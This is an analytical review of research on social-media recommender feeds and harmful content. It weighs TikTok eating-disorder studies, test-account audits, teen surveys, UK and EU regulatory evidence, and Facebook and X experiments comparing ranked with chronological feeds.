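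The large multiple partly reflects how rare these videos are in healthy people's feeds. *Blurring the Boundaries* (Griffiths, Martyn and colleagues, 2026) studied what appears to be the same 42 patients, using a broader method of identifying videos. The patients received an average of 39 videos promoting eating disorders in a month, out of 5,871 in total. Dividing by 44 suggests that a healthy person would receive about one a month, though the two methods aren't strictly comparable. The number also varied widely among the patients, with half receiving 13 or fewer and one receiving 157.

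The 2024 study also tested whether the patients' own likes could explain the difference. A later review in *TikTok and Eating Disorders* (Griffiths, Hondrogiannis and Brittain, 2026) reports that patients were slightly more likely than healthy people to engage actively with dieting videos, but much more likely to receive them. Total use was about the same in both groups, so heavier scrolling doesn't explain the difference either. The review suggests that TikTok responded to passive signals such as watch time.

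The mental health audit supports that explanation, because its engaged accounts changed their feeds by watching alone, but it doesn't rule out an effect from likes. In the toy example of a feedback loop, a 20% advantage took over most of a feed after 30 rounds, so a slight difference in liking could also grow into a large difference in exposure. One month of data would miss the likes that started the process. Dondzilo, Rodgers and Dietel (2024), in *Association between engagement with appearance and eating related TikTok content*, found that students who engaged more with such content also reported more recommendations of it, but the survey relied on the students' own descriptions of their feeds.

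Even if likes explained none of the difference, someone with an eating disorder may still have prompted the videos by searching for diets or following creators who post about them. The comparison shows that vulnerable people receive far more of this material than others do, but it does not establish that the material reached them before they showed any interest.

The study also can't show whether the feeds made anyone more ill. People whose feeds leaned further towards these videos had more severe symptoms, but an illness can shape what a person watches. If that analysis combined patients and healthy people, the link could also reflect the difference between the two groups. Among the 42 patients alone, *Blurring the Boundaries* found no significant link between symptoms and the number of videos promoting eating disorders, although a modest effect could go undetected in so small a group. A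 recruitment notice, NEDC's *A Study of Tiktok Use*, describes research in which the same Melbourne team follows people for six months, which could help show whether the symptoms or the videos come first.

Recovery videos further complicate the idea of a request, because a feed could deliver the subject a person asked for and still show them harmful material. Among the 42 patients, those who received more recovery videos also tended to receive more videos that promoted eating disorders. The correlation was 0.81 (1 would be perfect) after accounting for how many videos each person received in total. This doesn't show that watching recovery videos leads to the harmful ones, since some people may linger on both. The researchers also examined 250 posts labelled as being about recovery and found that half contained something that reinforced an eating disorder, such as a comparison of bodies or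 a romantic portrayal of illness.

### Whether avoidance works

In the mental health audit, avoidant accounts received about a third fewer mental health videos than passive ones. Both types of account left mental health videos after about seven seconds, but the avoidant accounts watched everything else for much longer. That extra time probably explains most of the reduction. For someone trying to change a feed, watching other videos for longer may therefore help more than skipping alone.

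*AutoLike* offers some support for this. After the software had steered a feed towards a subject, it skipped every one of the next 50 videos, so its behaviour no longer favoured any subject. The feeds kept showing pets and sports at about the same rate. The total number of sad mental health videos rose during this period from twice the control's to three times, although the account had stopped liking them. This rise came from a single account and may be chance, but 50 skips didn't remove these videos from the feed.

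Stronger signals may work better than skipping. In the cooking experiment described earlier, the "Not Interested" button reduced videos on a subject much more than skipping did, but nobody has established that it does the same for eating disorder content. The 2026 review suggests that patients try the button, block creators or reset the feed, but warns that these steps are untested and that the old recommendations may return.

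Avoiding a subject may also be harder for patients than for software. Loughborough University's *New research shows social media algorithms can both harm and help people* describes interviews with people who had current or past eating disorders, some of whom had looked for recovery content but were led back by the feed to videos about diets and bodies. In the 2024 study, patients found it much harder than healthy people did to stop using TikTok, though both groups used it for similar amounts of time.

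The avoidant accounts never lingered on a video, as a person might when something upsets or tempts them. Suppose a person leaves three of four diet videos after seven seconds but watches the fourth for 32 seconds. They average about 13 seconds per video, nearly twice as long as the passive accounts spent on any video, so TikTok could mistake their mostly successful avoidance for interest.

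## Teenage test accounts, repeated tests and what teenagers report

In the mental health audit, lingering on videos was enough to change a TikTok feed. Campaign groups have set up TikTok accounts with a stated age of 13 and used them to send stronger signals, usually likes. Their tests show how quickly a new account can start to receive harmful videos, but with most of these accounts the groups had in effect asked for videos on the subject. Surveys of real teenagers can show that they see harmful videos they never looked for, but not that anyone's feed is getting worse.

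### Eight new accounts on TikTok

*Deadly by Design* (2022) describes a test of eight new TikTok accounts, two each in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. In each country, one account had a randomly generated female name and the other had a username about losing weight. The report was published by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter regulation of online platforms.

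Researchers recorded the first 30 minutes of each account's For You feed. When a video was about body image, mental health, eating disorders or self-harm, they watched it for 10 seconds and liked it. They scrolled past all other videos immediately.

| Subject of the video | Four accounts with ordinary names | Four accounts with weight-loss names |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 98 | 249 |
| Body image | 87 | 17 |
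| Eating disorders | 29 | 35 |
| Self-harm and suicide | 6 | 74 |
| Total | 220 | 375 |

The accounts with ordinary names saw their first suicide video after 2 minutes and 38 seconds, and their first video about eating disorders within 8 minutes. The Center classes both subjects as harmful. The accounts with weight-loss names received about three times as many harmful videos as the others, and about 12 times as many videos on self-harm and suicide. The Center concludes that TikTok "identifies the user's vulnerability and capitalizes on it".

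The body image figures make that conclusion doubtful. If TikTok had responded to the usernames, those accounts should have received more videos about diets and weight, but they received 17, compared with 87 for the accounts with ordinary names. Chance could explain much of the difference, since even TikTok accounts that behave identically receive quite different feeds. Liking every mental health video also quickly magnifies any early difference between feeds. With only four accounts of each kind, one or two unusual feeds could have produced most of the 74 videos.

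In the test's accounts with weight-loss names, mental health videos rose from 6% of everything shown in the first 10 minutes to 27% in the last 10. However, the accounts liked all of these videos, so they had requested the subject. Liking a video about anxiety isn't a request for one about self-harm, but these accounts liked the self-harm videos too. The rise is therefore good evidence of fast personalisation and poor evidence of unrequested drift.

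The Center mostly reports its results as rates over time, such as one harmful video every 206 seconds for the accounts with ordinary names. These rates are hard to apply to a normal user, because an account that immediately skips most videos gets through far more of them than a person does. The four accounts with ordinary names spent 2,200 of their 7,200 seconds on the 220 relevant videos. If each skipped video took two seconds, they had time to skip about 2,500 others, and harmful videos would make up about 1.3% of what they were shown. The same estimate gives about 5.2% for the accounts with weight-loss names. Both shares are still high for a 13-year-old's feed.

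Some of the videos in the harmful categories may have been helpful. The Center included recovery and educational videos because researchers often couldn't determine a video's intent and because even well-meant videos can distress people.

The group also tested YouTube's recommendations about eating disorders and repeated the test between 2024 and 2026. Over that period, the share of harmful videos fell from about one in three to about one in nine. This is a large improvement if the method stayed the same, but the chance that a teenager sees at least one harmful video fell by less. In a list of ten recommendations, it would fall from 98% to 69%, assuming each recommendation is independent of the others. Repeated tests like this measure how a platform changes from year to year, not how one person's feed changes. The fall could have come from a new ranking method, faster removals or fewer uploads.

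### The second hour of "The Looks Trap"

In 2026 the group, now called the Center for Countering Digital Harm, published *The Looks Trap*, a report on TikTok and "looksmaxxing", an online trend that promotes extreme ways of changing one's appearance. According to *Protect Kids from Online Harm*, the group's campaign page about the report, researchers posed as 13-year-old boys. One account received harmful looksmaxxing content within eight minutes, and another received suicide and self-harm content within five.

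According to Zakon.kz's *Алгоритмы TikTok подвергли критике после эксперимента с подростковыми аккаунтами*, a Kazakh news report based on a WIRED article, the researchers used six accounts in the United States, Britain and Ireland and examined 6,781 recommended posts. The accounts imitated an interest in workouts, appearance and looksmaxxing.

Recommendations about suicide and self-harm rose 19-fold after researchers "simulated worsening body anxiety", according to the campaign page. Zakon.kz describes the rise as the difference between the first hour of viewing and the second, which makes it sound as if the feeds got worse by themselves. But the researchers had changed how the accounts behaved, so the increase shows how TikTok responded to that change and isn't evidence of passive drift. If they had kept the behaviour of three of the six accounts the same, they could have separated the effect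 of the new behaviour from the effect of another hour on the app.

A 19-fold rise can also mean very different amounts of suicide and self-harm content. If half of the 6,781 posts came in each hour, a rise from 2 such posts to 38 would bring them to 1.1% of the second hour's recommendations, while a rise from 10 to 190 would bring them to 5.6%. The researchers also judged that one in four posts in the second hour broke TikTok's rules. This figure is easier to interpret because it is a share of the feed.

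A TikTok representative rejected the findings, saying the experiment did not reflect how teenagers really behave in the app, and pointed to the company's safety settings for minors, parental controls and removal of posts that break its rules. The objection is fair for typical teenagers. It is less convincing for the first few minutes of the experiment, since many boys watch workout videos, though these accounts had also shown an interest in looksmaxxing. Some teenagers also become more anxious about their bodies, and a feed that responds by showing them self-harm content has failed them, whether or not that counts as drift.

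TikTok can run much better experiments than outsiders can, but these raise their own ethical problems. Bell (2026), in *Senators press TikTok on 'sinister' experiment*, reports that senators questioned the company about a test in which it withheld an algorithmic safety feature. A teenager who died by suicide was reportedly part of the test. Comparing people with and without such a feature could be a far more reliable way to find out whether it reduces harmful recommendations than using six test accounts. It also means denying some users, possibly including children, a protection that the company has reason to think works.

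### Two Instagram accounts interested in self-improvement

A test of Instagram in June 2026 came closer to testing what the app recommends without user requests. The Combat Antisemitism Movement, an advocacy group, created two accounts that interacted only with mainstream, non-political posts. One focused on wellness and "biohacking", and the other followed fitness and discipline creators. The group browsed with each account for 45 minutes a day on three consecutive days.

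According to JNS's *Instagram algorithm steers users toward antisemitic content within days, watchdog says*, the wellness account received 59 "classifiable" videos, of which more than 32% (about 19) contained coded or explicit antisemitism. For the fitness account, it was 24% of 71 videos (about 17). Neither account had done anything that could reasonably be called a request for antisemitic content.

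The evidence that the share of antisemitic videos grew over time is much weaker. The researchers list this growth as one of their main findings, and nine of the wellness account's antisemitic videos came in a single session on the third day. But they also report antisemitic videos in the first session, before the accounts had much history. JNS adds that 17 of the fitness account's antisemitic videos came in one session. Since 24% of 71 is about 17, that session must have contained all or nearly all of them, which looks more like a burst than a gradual rise.

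The percentages may also exaggerate how much of the feed was antisemitic. Three 45-minute sessions total 135 minutes, so 59 videos would average more than two minutes each, which is long for Instagram. The researchers may have left out many videos they could not classify. If the wellness account was actually shown 400 videos, the same 19 would make up less than 5% of its feed. Identifying coded antisemitism also takes judgement, and the people judging worked for a group that campaigns against antisemitism.

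The recommendations also included false claims about food and conspiracy theories about digital identity systems. Some people who follow wellness creators presumably watch such videos too, and a recommender could learn that connection, just as Facebook's apparently linked parenting pages to QAnon groups. This makes the result plausible and suggests that an interest in wellness could also lead to health misinformation. But two accounts are too few to show how often this happens, and without a control account, the test can't separate the effect of an interest in self-improvement from what Instagram was showing everyone that week.

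### What students in England reported

*Algorithmically driven exposure to online self-harm content* (Bear, Soneson and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from the 2025 OxWell Student Survey, which covered 32,102 students aged 11 to 18 at 49 schools and colleges, mainly in Liverpool and Oxfordshire. Of the 28,797 who answered the relevant question, 34.5% had come across self-harm content online in the past month. Almost all of these students reported how they had come across it, and they could choose more than one route.

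| How students came across the content | Share of the 9,802 who named a route | Share of all 28,797 who answered |
|---|---|---|
| In their feed or as a suggestion | 66.2% | 22.5% |
| Embedded in unrelated content | 23.5% | 8.0% |
| By accident, such as a misleading link | 12.1% | 4.1% |
| Someone shared it | 8.1% | 2.8% |
| They searched for it | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| Another way | 15.1% | 5.1% |

Among those who named a route, 72.9% chose only feeds, embedded content or accidents. This is much better evidence than any test account can give that real teenagers often see self-harm content without looking for it. It also partly answers TikTok's complaint that researchers' accounts don't behave like teenagers.

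The survey provides less evidence about the cause of the exposure. The paper's title calls it "algorithmically driven", but the answer students chose was "It appeared in my feed or was suggested while I was browsing". That could include posts from friends or accounts they follow, which would also appear in a chronological feed.

Some of the exposure may also have followed an earlier request. A student who searched for self-harm content in December and saw more of it in February could truthfully choose only the feed as the source. Others may have lingered on related videos without thinking of that as a choice. Bear and colleagues suggest that posts about mental health, body image or distress could lead to more targeted material in this way, but the survey didn't measure what students watched or liked. They also acknowledge that asking what students had "come across" may have discouraged some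 from reporting their searches.

Students in the survey decided for themselves what counted as self-harm content, so their answers could include recovery stories and awareness campaigns as well as images of injuries or posts that encourage self-harm. In the 2023 survey, about two-thirds of students who had searched for such content gave potentially positive reasons, such as finding support.

None of this shows drift, because each student answered once. A feed with a tiny and constant share of self-harm content could produce the same headline figure. Suppose that every student watches 200 videos a day, or 6,000 a month, and that one video in 14,000 is about self-harm. The chance of seeing at least one in a month is:

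1 − (13,999/14,000)⁶⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 35%

This is almost exactly what the survey found, although nobody's feed in the example gets any worse.

However, the example doesn't fit how often students saw the content. If every feed were the same, only about 3% of the students who saw any self-harm content would see it more than twice. In the survey, 45% of exposed students had seen it "a few times" or "several times" rather than "once or twice", as had 41% of those who reported only passive routes. Some students' feeds must therefore contain much more of it than others', or some students must spend far more time online. Personalisation would produce this pattern, but so would following different accounts or having friends who post about self-harm.

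Students with more symptoms of depression were more likely to see self-harm content, including by passive routes alone. After allowing for other differences between students, a one-standard-deviation increase in depression score was associated with 53% higher odds of passive-only exposure. As with TikTok users who have eating disorders, it is unclear whether the symptoms or the videos came first. To test for drift, researchers would need to follow the same students for months and record what appeared in their feeds, what they searched for and what they watched.

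### Before and after the Online Safety Act

New child-safety duties under the UK's Online Safety Act came into force in July 2025. They require platforms to prevent children from encountering content that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, and to protect children in certain age groups from other harmful material, such as content that promotes depression. If feeds were the main source of such content and platforms obeyed the law, children's exposure should have fallen.

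The Molly Rose Foundation's *Children’s exposure to suicide, self-harm, and eating disorder content on social media* (2026) compares two surveys of 13- to 17-year-olds. The Foundation is a British charity that campaigns for online safety. The first survey took place just before the duties began and had 1,897 respondents. The second had 1,825, at 21 schools, in April and May 2026.

The surveys asked what children had seen in the past week on TikTok, Instagram, X, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat. In 2025, 37% had seen at least one type of content that the Foundation classes as high risk. In 2026, 34% had, a difference that was not statistically significant.

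| Type of high-risk content | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Makes suicidal thoughts seem normal or appealing | 9% | 7% |
| Encourages suicide | 5% | 5% |
| Shows self-harm | 15% | 11% |
| Makes self-harm seem normal or appealing | 8% | 7% |
| Encourages self-harm | 6% | 5% |
| Concerns feeling hopeless, despairing or suicidal | 22% | 22% |
| Makes depression seem normal or appealing | 17% | 14% |
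| Encourages eating disorders | 12% | 10% |

The Foundation concludes that "disturbingly little has changed". That fairly describes the overall figure, but the figure doesn't show that the duties had no effect. Given the size of the two samples, the difference between 37% and 34% is compatible with anything from no fall to a fall of about six percentage points. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the children answered in whole classes, and classmates tend to see similar things.

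No type of content became more common, and three types fell by a statistically significant amount. The clearest fall was in content that shows self-harm, from 15% to 11%. The overall figure was bound to change less because it counts every child who saw any of the eight types, so it can't drop below 22% while 22% of children see posts about hopelessness. These posts may also be the hardest for a platform to judge, since they could include a classmate's honest account of a bad week.

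Other things also changed between the two surveys. Weekly use of YouTube rose from 77% to 80%, and weekly use of X fell from 17% to 13%. The children's ages differed slightly, though the Foundation found very similar results when it weighted the second sample to match the first. The surveys took place at different times of year, and platforms were changing their products for reasons unrelated to British law. Publicity about the new law may have made children more likely to notice and report harmful posts, which could hide a real improvement.

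A comparison group would deal with some of these problems. If exposure in a similar country without such duties had risen from 37% to 41% over the same months, the three-point fall in Britain would suggest that the duties reduced exposure by seven points. If exposure in the other country had also fallen by three points, the duties would seem to have had no effect. The two British surveys can't distinguish between these cases.

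The answers about where children saw the content are more useful for judging feeds. Depending on the theme, 59 to 62% of children who had seen potentially harmful content had seen it in feeds of suggested posts, more than twice the share who had seen it in comments. Unlike the OxWell answer, the feed option referred to suggested content, such as TikTok's For You page. Of the children who had seen high-risk content, 76% had seen it on TikTok and 23% on Instagram.

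Children also spend more time on TikTok, which explains part of the gap. The Foundation therefore compared only children who used each platform for between 30 minutes and two hours a day. Among them, 30% of TikTok users had seen high-risk content there, compared with 28% on X, 13% on Instagram and 7% on YouTube. The figure for X may be wrong, because the report gives the same number of children, 188, for this group as for all X users. The difference between TikTok and Instagram is more reliable, since each group had over 500 children. It could reflect how TikTok ranks videos, what people post there or which children prefer it.

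The Foundation blames the regulator, Ofcom, for what it calls weak implementation of the Act. It wants the government to restrict personalised recommender systems unless they meet strict safety conditions, but it opposes a ban on social media for children. The University of Oxford's *New study reveals a third of adolescents have seen self-harm content online* notes that ministers have announced such a ban for under-16s, to start next year.

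The ban will make the effect of the 2025 duties harder to measure. OxWell runs every two years, and its 2025 survey took place between February and May, before the duties began, so the next one should provide a second and much larger comparison. But if the ban has started by then, either measure could explain a fall in exposure among younger students. Students aged 16 to 18 would still be informative, because the ban would not apply to them and the duties protect those under 18.

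### The European Commission's findings on TikTok

The European Commission has issued three sets of preliminary findings against TikTok in 2026 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Qazinform's *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful ‘rabbit hole’ recommendations* reports that the first, in February, covered addictive design and the second, in July, covered protecting minors. The third covered TikTok's recommendations.

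In its February findings, the EU objected to features such as infinite scrolling, autoplay and push notifications, according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*. These features affect how long people stay on the app more than which videos they see. Time on the app still matters, because even a low rate of harmful videos adds up over a long session. More than half of the TikTok users in the Molly Rose Foundation's 2026 survey estimated that they spent over two hours a day on TikTok.

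The third set of findings is more relevant to drift. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* identifies the breach as the "rabbit hole effect" of TikTok's recommender system. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny*, the Commission reasons that when someone repeatedly watches or likes videos about sadness, isolation or body image, the system treats this as interest and recommends more of the same. The Commission's preliminary view is that TikTok neither assessed this risk properly nor did enough to reduce it.

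This is a feedback loop that starts with the user's attention, as it did for the accounts that lingered in the mental health audit. The reasoning doesn't depend on TikTok introducing people to subjects they have shown no interest in, so it provides little evidence about unrequested drift.

The Commission also argues that TikTok's "Not Interested" button may not be enough to change a feed, because the system gives more weight to viewing time than to users' explicit requests. In the cooking experiment by Kaplan and colleagues, the button worked much better than skipping. Both could be right if the button works for people who also stop watching a subject but not for people who press it and still linger on some of the videos. People who struggle to look away from diet videos may well linger on them even after pressing the button.

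TikTok rejected the third set of findings, telling Reuters that the Commission had made "fundamentally inaccurate" statements and that users have direct control over what they see. None of the three sets of findings is a final decision. TikTok can examine the Commission's documents and reply in writing, according to *Euroopa Komisjon*, a report by Estonia's public broadcaster, ERR. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

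The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on users' explicit preferences, make its controls easier to find, test the algorithm regularly and stop using viewing time as a signal for recommendations. Dropping viewing time would be a major change to the feed. If TikTok did this only in the EU, researchers could compare users there with users elsewhere over the same months. This would provide the comparison group that the British surveys lack and directly test how much recommendations of harmful content depend on viewing time.

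## Replacing the engagement-ranked feed with a chronological one

TikTok users in Europe differ from users elsewhere in language, news and law, which would confound a comparison between them. Randomly assigning real users to different feeds removes such differences on average. These users live through the same news and behave as they normally would, so a difference in what they see must come from the feed.

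Replacing the engagement-ranked feed is the most direct test of whether ranking causes exposure to harmful content. The best-known experiments replace it with a chronological feed, and their results depend heavily on what that feed contains.

### What changes when the ranking goes

A chronological feed also has a ranking rule, which favours whoever posts most often. Suppose a person follows 100 accounts, of which 95 post once a day and five post 20 times a day. The five busy accounts supply 100 of the 195 daily posts, or 51%. If their owners are angry about politics, this feed could easily be nastier than one ranked for engagement.

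The effect of a chronological feed also depends on whom the person follows. It will show few false health claims to someone who follows only relatives and a football club, unless a relative shares them. But someone who follows a dozen anti-vaccine campaigners will see everything they post, whereas a ranked feed might mix in other material.

Switching to time order removes the engagement predictions and usually the posts by strangers, which might make the feed less harmful. But it also removes any ranking penalties for posts the platform judges false or abusive, which might make it more harmful. The experiment measures only the combined effect of these changes, so it can't show what the engagement objective does by itself.

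According to Tech Policy Press, Facebook's leaked documents never mention a chronological feed as a reasonable alternative, partly because the many posts available to a feed are only coherent when ranked. Experiments that give participants a chronological feed also leave other people's feeds unchanged, so participants' friends still share what their ranked feeds show them, and creators still write posts to suit the ranking.

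Researchers can avoid some of these problems by building every feed themselves. Northwestern University (2026) describes an eight-week experiment on Bluesky, a social network similar to X. The team randomly assigned American Democrats and Republicans to an engagement-ranked feed, a chronological feed or a feed designed to limit the influence of extreme users. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic posts without making the platform less enjoyable. Because the team wrote all the ranking rules, it knew exactly what each feed rewarded, which outsiders can't know about Facebook or X.

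### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess et al., 2023) describes an experiment, run with Meta, on consenting users of Facebook and Instagram, with more than 20,000 participants on each platform. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, some participants had a chronological feed while others kept the usual ranked feed.

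Moving users to a chronological feed "substantially decreased the time they spent on the platforms and their activity", as quoted by Reason (2023). Its effects on content were mixed.

| Type of content | Share of the ranked feed on Facebook | Share of the ranked feed on Instagram | Effect of the chronological feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5% | 5.3% | Rose on both platforms |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | 1.3% | Rose on both platforms |
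| Uncivil | About 3% | About 2% | Fell on Facebook |

The fall in uncivil posts fits the idea that engagement ranking favours hostility, since an insult can draw comments from people on both sides.

The rise in content from untrustworthy sources is harder to reconcile with that idea. Facebook's ranked feed may have been limiting some of this content, since the company changed how it ranked health and civic posts in spring 2020 and also penalized individual posts. Unreliable pages may also post more often than others, which would make them more visible in a chronological feed. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

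These figures are shares of the feed, and people on the chronological feed spent less time scrolling, so the share of untrustworthy posts could rise while the number each person saw fell. For example, if a person saw a third fewer posts on Facebook, the untrustworthy share would have to rise by more than half, from 2.6% to above 3.9%, before that person saw more untrustworthy posts.

Political attitudes did not change significantly. The experiment could detect an average change as small as about 0.03 standard deviations in people's hostility towards the other party. This hostility has grown by roughly that much per year in the United States since 1978, so the result rules out a large shift within a few weeks but not a slow one over many years. It also doesn't contradict the findings about content, because people can see more insults without changing their opinion of a party.

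### Emergency measures during the experiment

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected that the ranked feed in the experiment was not Facebook's usual one. According to University College Dublin, Facebook introduced 63 temporary changes around the start of November 2020 to make untrustworthy election news less visible. Jackson (2024) describes these "break glass" measures as attempts to slow the spread of viral posts and moderate inflammatory ones more heavily. If they stayed in place until 23 December, they covered more than half of the experiment.

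The critique *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* reports that the measures systematically reduced misinformation in the group with the ranked feed, cutting views of it by 24% or more. A penalty that works through ranking can't affect a chronological feed, so the measures would have made the chronological feed look worse by comparison.

Suppose both feeds normally contain four false posts in every 100. If emergency penalties cut the ranked feed's number to three, the chronological feed will contain a third more false posts than the ranked one. Readers could wrongly conclude that Facebook's everyday ranking protects people from false claims.

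The random assignment is still sound, so the experiment shows how a chronological feed compared with the ranking Facebook used that autumn. The criticism limits how far the result applies to other periods, but it doesn't undermine the finding on uncivil posts. If the emergency measures removed hostile posts from the ranked feed, the usual difference in incivility between the two feeds may be larger than the experiment found.

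The criticism is also evidence that the amount of misinformation in an engagement-ranked feed depends partly on what else the company builds into the ranking. Facebook's feed still ranked posts by predicted engagement in November 2020, but it contained noticeably less misinformation after the company added the emergency measures.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Guess and colleagues only switched the algorithm off, while *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also tested switching it on. The researchers didn't need the company's help because X, formerly Twitter, let users choose between a ranked feed, For You, and a chronological one, Following.

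The participants in the experiment were Americans who used X at least several times a month. In July 2023 they were randomly assigned to the engagement-ranked or the chronological feed and paid to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, about three-quarters had been using the ranked feed beforehand. Roughly 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

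The table shows the average effects in standard deviations. Each column compares people who had to switch with people who started on the same feed and stayed on it.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on (1,206 people) | Switching it off (3,759 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06, not significant |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04, not significant |
| Belief that the criminal investigations of Donald Trump were unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00, not significant |
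| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01, not significant |
| All these political attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02, not significant |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00, not significant | 0.00, not significant |

The changes were small but not trivial. For example, about 25% of people who switched to the algorithmic feed called the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with about 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The effects seem to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to test this reliably.

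To see what the algorithm promoted, the researchers had some participants run a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in both feeds. News organisations supplied 26.7% of the posts in the chronological feed and 11.3% in the ranked one. The ranked feed had a larger share of posts from political activists (27.3%, compared with 21.5% in the chronological feed) and entertainment accounts (51.6%, compared with 42.4%). It also had a larger share of conservative posts (17.1%, compared with 14.6%) and a slightly larger share of liberal posts (33.0%, compared with 32.0%). The average post in the ranked feed had 13,212 likes, nearly five times as many as in the chronological feed.

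None of these categories is harmful in itself. A feed with fewer news organisations and more activists might contain more false claims, but the researchers labelled posts by politics and type of account, not by accuracy. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), an audit of real people's Twitter timelines, found that the ranked timeline contained less news than the chronological one but of higher quality, so a drop in the amount of news doesn't necessarily make the remaining news worse.

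### How a ranked feed can change what people ask for

Switching the algorithm on appears to shift people's opinions, but switching it off doesn't shift them back. Gauthier and colleagues suggest this is because people keep following accounts they discovered in the ranked feed after they leave it. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithm followed a conservative account afterwards, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. Switching the algorithm off made no significant difference to whom people followed.

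Switching on the algorithm also appeared to change participants' chronological feeds. At the end of the study, the chronological feeds of people who had switched it on would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. The two groups' chronological feeds hadn't differed before the experiment, which makes a chance imbalance at the start less likely.

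An auditor who arrived after the seven weeks would count posts from these accounts as requested, because the person did choose to follow them. But the person might never have followed them without the algorithm's suggestion. A single follow can also have a large effect on a chronological feed, since an account that posts 20 times a day takes up as much space as 20 accounts that each post once a day.

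Experiments that only switch an algorithm off could underestimate its total effect. By 2020, many Facebook users had spent years following pages and joining groups that the company had recommended, and a chronological feed would still show them posts from those pages and groups. The counterfactual bots on YouTube had a similar limitation.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that opinions shifted. The data on followed accounts cover about 550 people who started on the chronological feed, so the difference between 8.0% and 11.7% is roughly ten people. The analysis of their later feeds relies on an even smaller group who ran the browser extension.

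People who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment were also slightly older, better educated and more interested in hard news than the rest. Adjusting for these differences did not change the results, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that the groups could differ in ways the study didn't measure, such as a desire for control. Many of the chronological users had probably used the ranked feed at some point, since it was the default. If a first exposure has a lasting effect, it is a little surprising that another seven weeks of it changed so much, although X may have altered its algorithm in the meantime.

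No participant in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again. A group that used the ranked feed for seven weeks and then returned to the chronological feed for another seven would have tested the explanation much more directly. If the changes in their opinions and followed accounts had persisted, it would be hard to attribute the asymmetry to differences between users.

### AI-driven accounts on X after the 2024 election

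Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, measured toxic content on X, which the 2023 experiment did not. They planned 1,120 accounts, 80 for each of 14 fictional personas. Only 826 ran because many failed X's verification checks, according to an appendix, although the abstract describes all 1,120 as deployed.

Each persona had an age, gender, home, race, level of education and set of political views based on American survey data. The language model GPT-4o read every post and chose whether that persona would like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. The accounts ran between 5 and 28 November 2024. The plan was for four ten-minute sessions a day on each feed. Half of the accounts were active for 12 days or fewer.

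| Type of post | Share of the chronological feed | Approximate share of the ranked feed | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | 43.4% | +14.2% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | 18.4% | +23.3% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | 6.1% | −6.1%, not significant |
| Toxic | 3.9% | 5.4% | +39.2% |
| Polarising | 14.0% | 18.5% | +32.3% |

"Polarising" here means that a post sets one group against another in moral terms, such as by blaming one of them. The relative increase in toxic posts is large, but the absolute increase is small. A person who reads 200 posts a day would see about 11 toxic ones instead of 8. The true relative increase could plausibly be from 14% to 70%.

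The averages combine very different results for left- and right-leaning personas. The ranked feed contained 80% more toxic posts than the chronological one for left-leaning personas, but there was no significant difference for right-leaning ones. The ranked feed increased right-leaning posts by a similar amount for both groups, so X wasn't simply giving people more of the politics they agreed with.

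The accounts' behavior might explain part of this. They opened the replies to 57% of posts, liked 6% and followed a new account only 13 times. They were instructed to respond to at least one post in five, but they responded to nearly two-thirds. A left-leaning persona might open the replies under a right-wing insult to see people argue with it, and X could count that as interest, much as Facebook's formula counted angry reactions. Real people who scroll past most posts might see a smaller increase.

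X also partly shaped the chronological feed. Before the audit began, each account chose whom to follow from X's page of suggestions, and hardly any accounts followed anyone else later. Even in the chronological feed, right-leaning posts outnumbered left-leaning ones by more than two to one, although eight of the 14 personas leaned left. The suggestions may have favoured the right, or posts about Donald Trump's victory may have dominated that month. If the suggestions did favour the right, comparing the two feeds would not measure that part of X's influence.

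Morosini and colleagues also point out that the ranked feed includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. The difference between the feeds therefore reflects both where the posts came from and how X ordered them. Another audit from the same election, *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024), suggests that the source of the posts matters. It used 120 accounts, including 30 that followed nobody and so had requested no one's posts. According to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), which summarises that audit, right-leaning accounts gained most from being shown to people who didn't follow them.

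### Hostility, politics and false claims

The experiments on Facebook and X and the audit of X agree on some kinds of content and disagree on others.

| Type of content | Facebook, 2020 | X experiment, 2023 | X audit, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncivil or toxic | More in the ranked feed | – | More in the ranked feed |
| Political | More in the chronological feed | More in the ranked feed | More in the ranked feed |
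| From untrustworthy sources | More in the chronological feed | – | – |
| From news organisations | – | More in the chronological feed | – |

The clearest evidence against engagement ranking concerns hostility. Ranked feeds contained more of it than chronological ones on two platforms with different owners, four years apart. The Twitter audit that also tested stated preferences found more anger in the ranked timeline too. However, posts by strangers, rather than the engagement predictions, may account for much of the difference on X.

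The amount of political content moved in opposite directions on Facebook and X, so predicting engagement doesn't inevitably increase it. Facebook had weakened part of its formula for civic posts before the experiment. X may have made different choices, and Gauthier and colleagues note that a feed's political effects depend on its owner's preferences. Predicting engagement could also explain the rightward tilt on X, but a company could produce such a tilt in other ways.

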